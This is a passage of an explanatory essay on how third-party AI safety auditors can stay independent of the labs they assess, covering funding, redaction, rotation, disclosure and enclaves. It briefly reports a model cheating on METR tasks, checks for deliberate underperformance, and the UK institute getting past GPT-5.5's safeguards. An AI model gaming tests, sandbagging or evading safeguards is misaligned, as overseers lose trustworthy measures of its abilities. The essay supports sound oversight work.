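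Apollo Research also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but an employee who knows about a problem can't safely tell Apollo in private. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

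Anthropic's terms had an early test on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

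METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor under Anthropic's editorial control would have found this much harder to publish.

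Readers still can't judge the disagreement themselves because they can't see the evidence, and in October METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic could make these reports much more credible by letting a second, independently chosen evaluator read the unredacted version and publish an opinion on it.

### Who pays the auditors

METR is among the best-funded independent evaluators. In its August 2026 funding update, it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its total contributions for 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the growth is large. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it examines employ thousands.

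Refusing fees has not made METR fully independent. It has disclosed that free use of AI products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies that provide them. Even if donors pay for its staff and computers, an auditor still depends on the company for access to the model.

The table compares four ways of paying.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example in AI |
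|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Money is available immediately | A harsh report may cost the auditor her next contract | Anthropic pays Accenture |
| A pooled levy on companies | No single company can punish an auditor by withholding her fee | The companies may try to control the fund | The fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie |
| Government | It can pay for audits that no company wants | A new minister can cut the budget or change the priorities | The UK's AI Security Institute |
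| Philanthropy | Auditors need no fee from the company | Donations are unpredictable, and donors have interests too | METR |

The pressure on an auditor whom the company pays can be much larger than one fee. Suppose she has a chance r of renewal after each audit. The number of further contracts she can expect is:

r / (1 − r)

Suppose an auditor has a 90 per cent chance of renewal after each contract, so she can expect nine more. If a harsh report permanently lowers that chance to 50 per cent, she can expect only one more. At $1 million per audit, the report costs her $8 million in expected fees. An honest auditor might therefore soften her wording even when nobody has threatened her.

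In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, which is probably too high because they used total capital spending, including spending on things other than general-purpose AI. Even $10 million would pay for at least one of the deep, year-long audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at several million dollars.

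The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit to run it and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked an audit could stop paying and weaken the fund. A levy set by law would remove that threat.

### Enron and the rules that followed

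Koivula and Tlaie take their main warning from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for Enron. Together these fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the partners and the office that handled Enron. An auditor's dependence on one client can therefore be hard to see in firm-wide accounts. Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's business without much harm, but the managers who run the joint group might depend on it.

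Enron also influenced which people at Andersen reviewed its accounts. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off the work. OpenAI can approve many of the individual members of its assessors' teams, which creates a similar risk even if the company never misuses that power.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors hires them, not the managers whose accounts they check. Auditors may not sell most consulting to companies they audit, and the lead partner must leave the audit after five years. If someone from the audit team takes a senior finance job at the company, the audit firm generally can't audit it for a year. American rules also bar auditors from direct business relationships with the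 companies they audit, which would almost certainly rule out an arrangement like Accenture's joint group.

The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. Koivula and Tlaie claim that research on financial auditing shows these incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. These studies don't support so strong a claim, but banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit is still an easy precaution.

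The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. The 2002 act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which examines a sample of each large firm's audits and can fine or ban auditors who do bad work. Some foreign governments would not let the board inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

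The board has had failures of its own. Before 2018, the accounting firm KPMG hired several of the board's former staff and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because its staff had altered old audit papers. An AI company could cheat in much the same way by hiring someone who wrote a secret AI test, because that person would still remember the questions even if they were encrypted inside an enclave. Auditors should retire questions known to anyone who leaves for a company they test.

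### Choosing auditors by lot or by rotation

Financial auditing offers little evidence on what happens when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor, because listed companies rarely work that way. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is more helpful. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed several things at once for a randomly chosen group of factories:

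- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The remaining factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

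The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and pollution is easier to measure twice than a model's tendency to deceive people. The result is still the best available argument for a fund that assigns auditors, and it suggests the fund should also pay for repeat tests.

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, and few are qualified to audit AI. A fund could draw lots within each speciality. If three organisations can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, each has a one-in-three chance of getting the audit, and a harsh report doesn't reduce its chance next time. The company could object to an auditor over a conflict of interest but not over its past findings.

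Another option, proposed by Koivula and Tlaie, is to rotate assessors who work with a single company, replacing them after a set period. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors take time to learn how a company works. The same will be true in AI, where METR needed three visits to get a reasonably complete set of transcripts about one incident.

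A programme with many auditors can rotate them without losing all their knowledge at once. If it has six and replaces one each year, five always know the company, and nobody stays longer than six years. An auditor with a fixed term also has less reason to please the company as the term ends, unless she hopes for a job there. She should have to wait at least a year before taking one. According to the outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols for its four assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

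### What a credible report states

An auditor can't remove every conflict of interest or get all the access she wants, but she can tell readers which conflicts remain and what access she lacked. In May 2026 OpenAI published advice on evaluation reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The table compares this advice with what a reader needs to know.

| Subject | What the report should state | Does OpenAI's playbook ask for it? |
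|---|---|---|
| Tests run | The claim tested, the model and its tools, the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget | Yes, in detail |
| Validity | Checks for cheating, refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance | Yes, in detail |
| Access | What the auditor asked for, what she received and when, and what the company refused | No |
| Editing | Who saw the draft, what changed, what the company redacted and which conclusions depend on it | No |
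| Conflicts of interest | Fees, free services, shares, other business and recent or planned moves between employers | No |
| Gaps | What the auditor couldn't check, and how that weakens the conclusions | Only for limits of the tests |

The playbook supports its technical items well. It cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In a UK institute test of hacking ability, giving the model ten times the computing budget improved its performance by up to 59 per cent. A reader who doesn't know the budget could badly underestimate what the model can do.

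The playbook concerns the validity of tests, so the missing items aren't necessarily an attempt to hide anything. But a technically perfect report can mislead if the company refused the most important test. In its principles of September 2026, OpenAI goes further by asking assessors to disclose their conflicts of interest and letting them control their findings. It also calls for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable if the deadline is fixed in advance, because without one a company could delay an awkward report until nobody uses the model any more.

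Evaluators have started to fill the gaps themselves. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed under it that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its model Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its test to fit, but then got only four days. The standard says that evaluators often need at least 20. The disclosure gives readers reason to put less weight on a clean result.

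METR's reports offer examples of what auditors can disclose. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, lists the private evidence METR considered, including five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, that METR approved the final version, and that the summary does not cover the model's alignment.

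The public record should also show when an auditor declines to give an assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its work, has an entry for Claude Opus 4.6 saying that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. The entry would be more informative if it gave the reason, but without the entry readers might assume that Apollo had found nothing wrong or hadn't looked.

The last row of the table matters most when a company fixes something late. With six hours of expert work, the UK institute found a way to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A report that mentioned only the discovery and the fix would have led readers to think an outsider had confirmed both.

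### Where an enclave helps with independence

An enclave can make some of these disclosures harder to fake. If the transparency log records every run and the hash of its program, nobody can secretly change the method, edit a score or leave a test out of the report.

An enclave can also settle some arguments about redaction in advance. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's report after seeing the findings. With an enclave, the two sides agree on what kind of result may leave it before either knows whether the result will be embarrassing. This works for scores and other short results, but it would not have helped much with METR's study of research at Anthropic, which drew on a private version of the company's risk report and many other internal records as well as model tests.

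The log can also record refusals. Suppose an auditor submits 40 programs and the company refuses nine. If the log gives the date and grounds for each refusal, readers can see if all nine concerned the same subject, such as deception. The auditor has to submit each program formally before discussing it with the company. Otherwise the company can talk her out of submitting those nine, and the log will show 31 submissions and no refusals.

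An enclave could also make the Gujarat reforms cheaper to copy, because a second auditor can rerun the first one's program. If a fund randomly chose which audits to repeat, an auditor tempted to misreport her results wouldn't know which of her audits would be checked.

None of this affects which auditors are admitted. A company can admit only auditors whose methods its model handles well, and the enclave will still produce valid signatures for all their results. The company can also approve every test this year and choose a gentler auditor next year. Whoever runs the programme should publish every application to audit a model, with the decision and the reasons. Keeping this list across years would let readers see whether auditors who publish harsh findings keep failing to get a second audit. The list won't include auditors who never applied because they expected a refusal, so the fund or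 a regulator should decide which auditors to admit.
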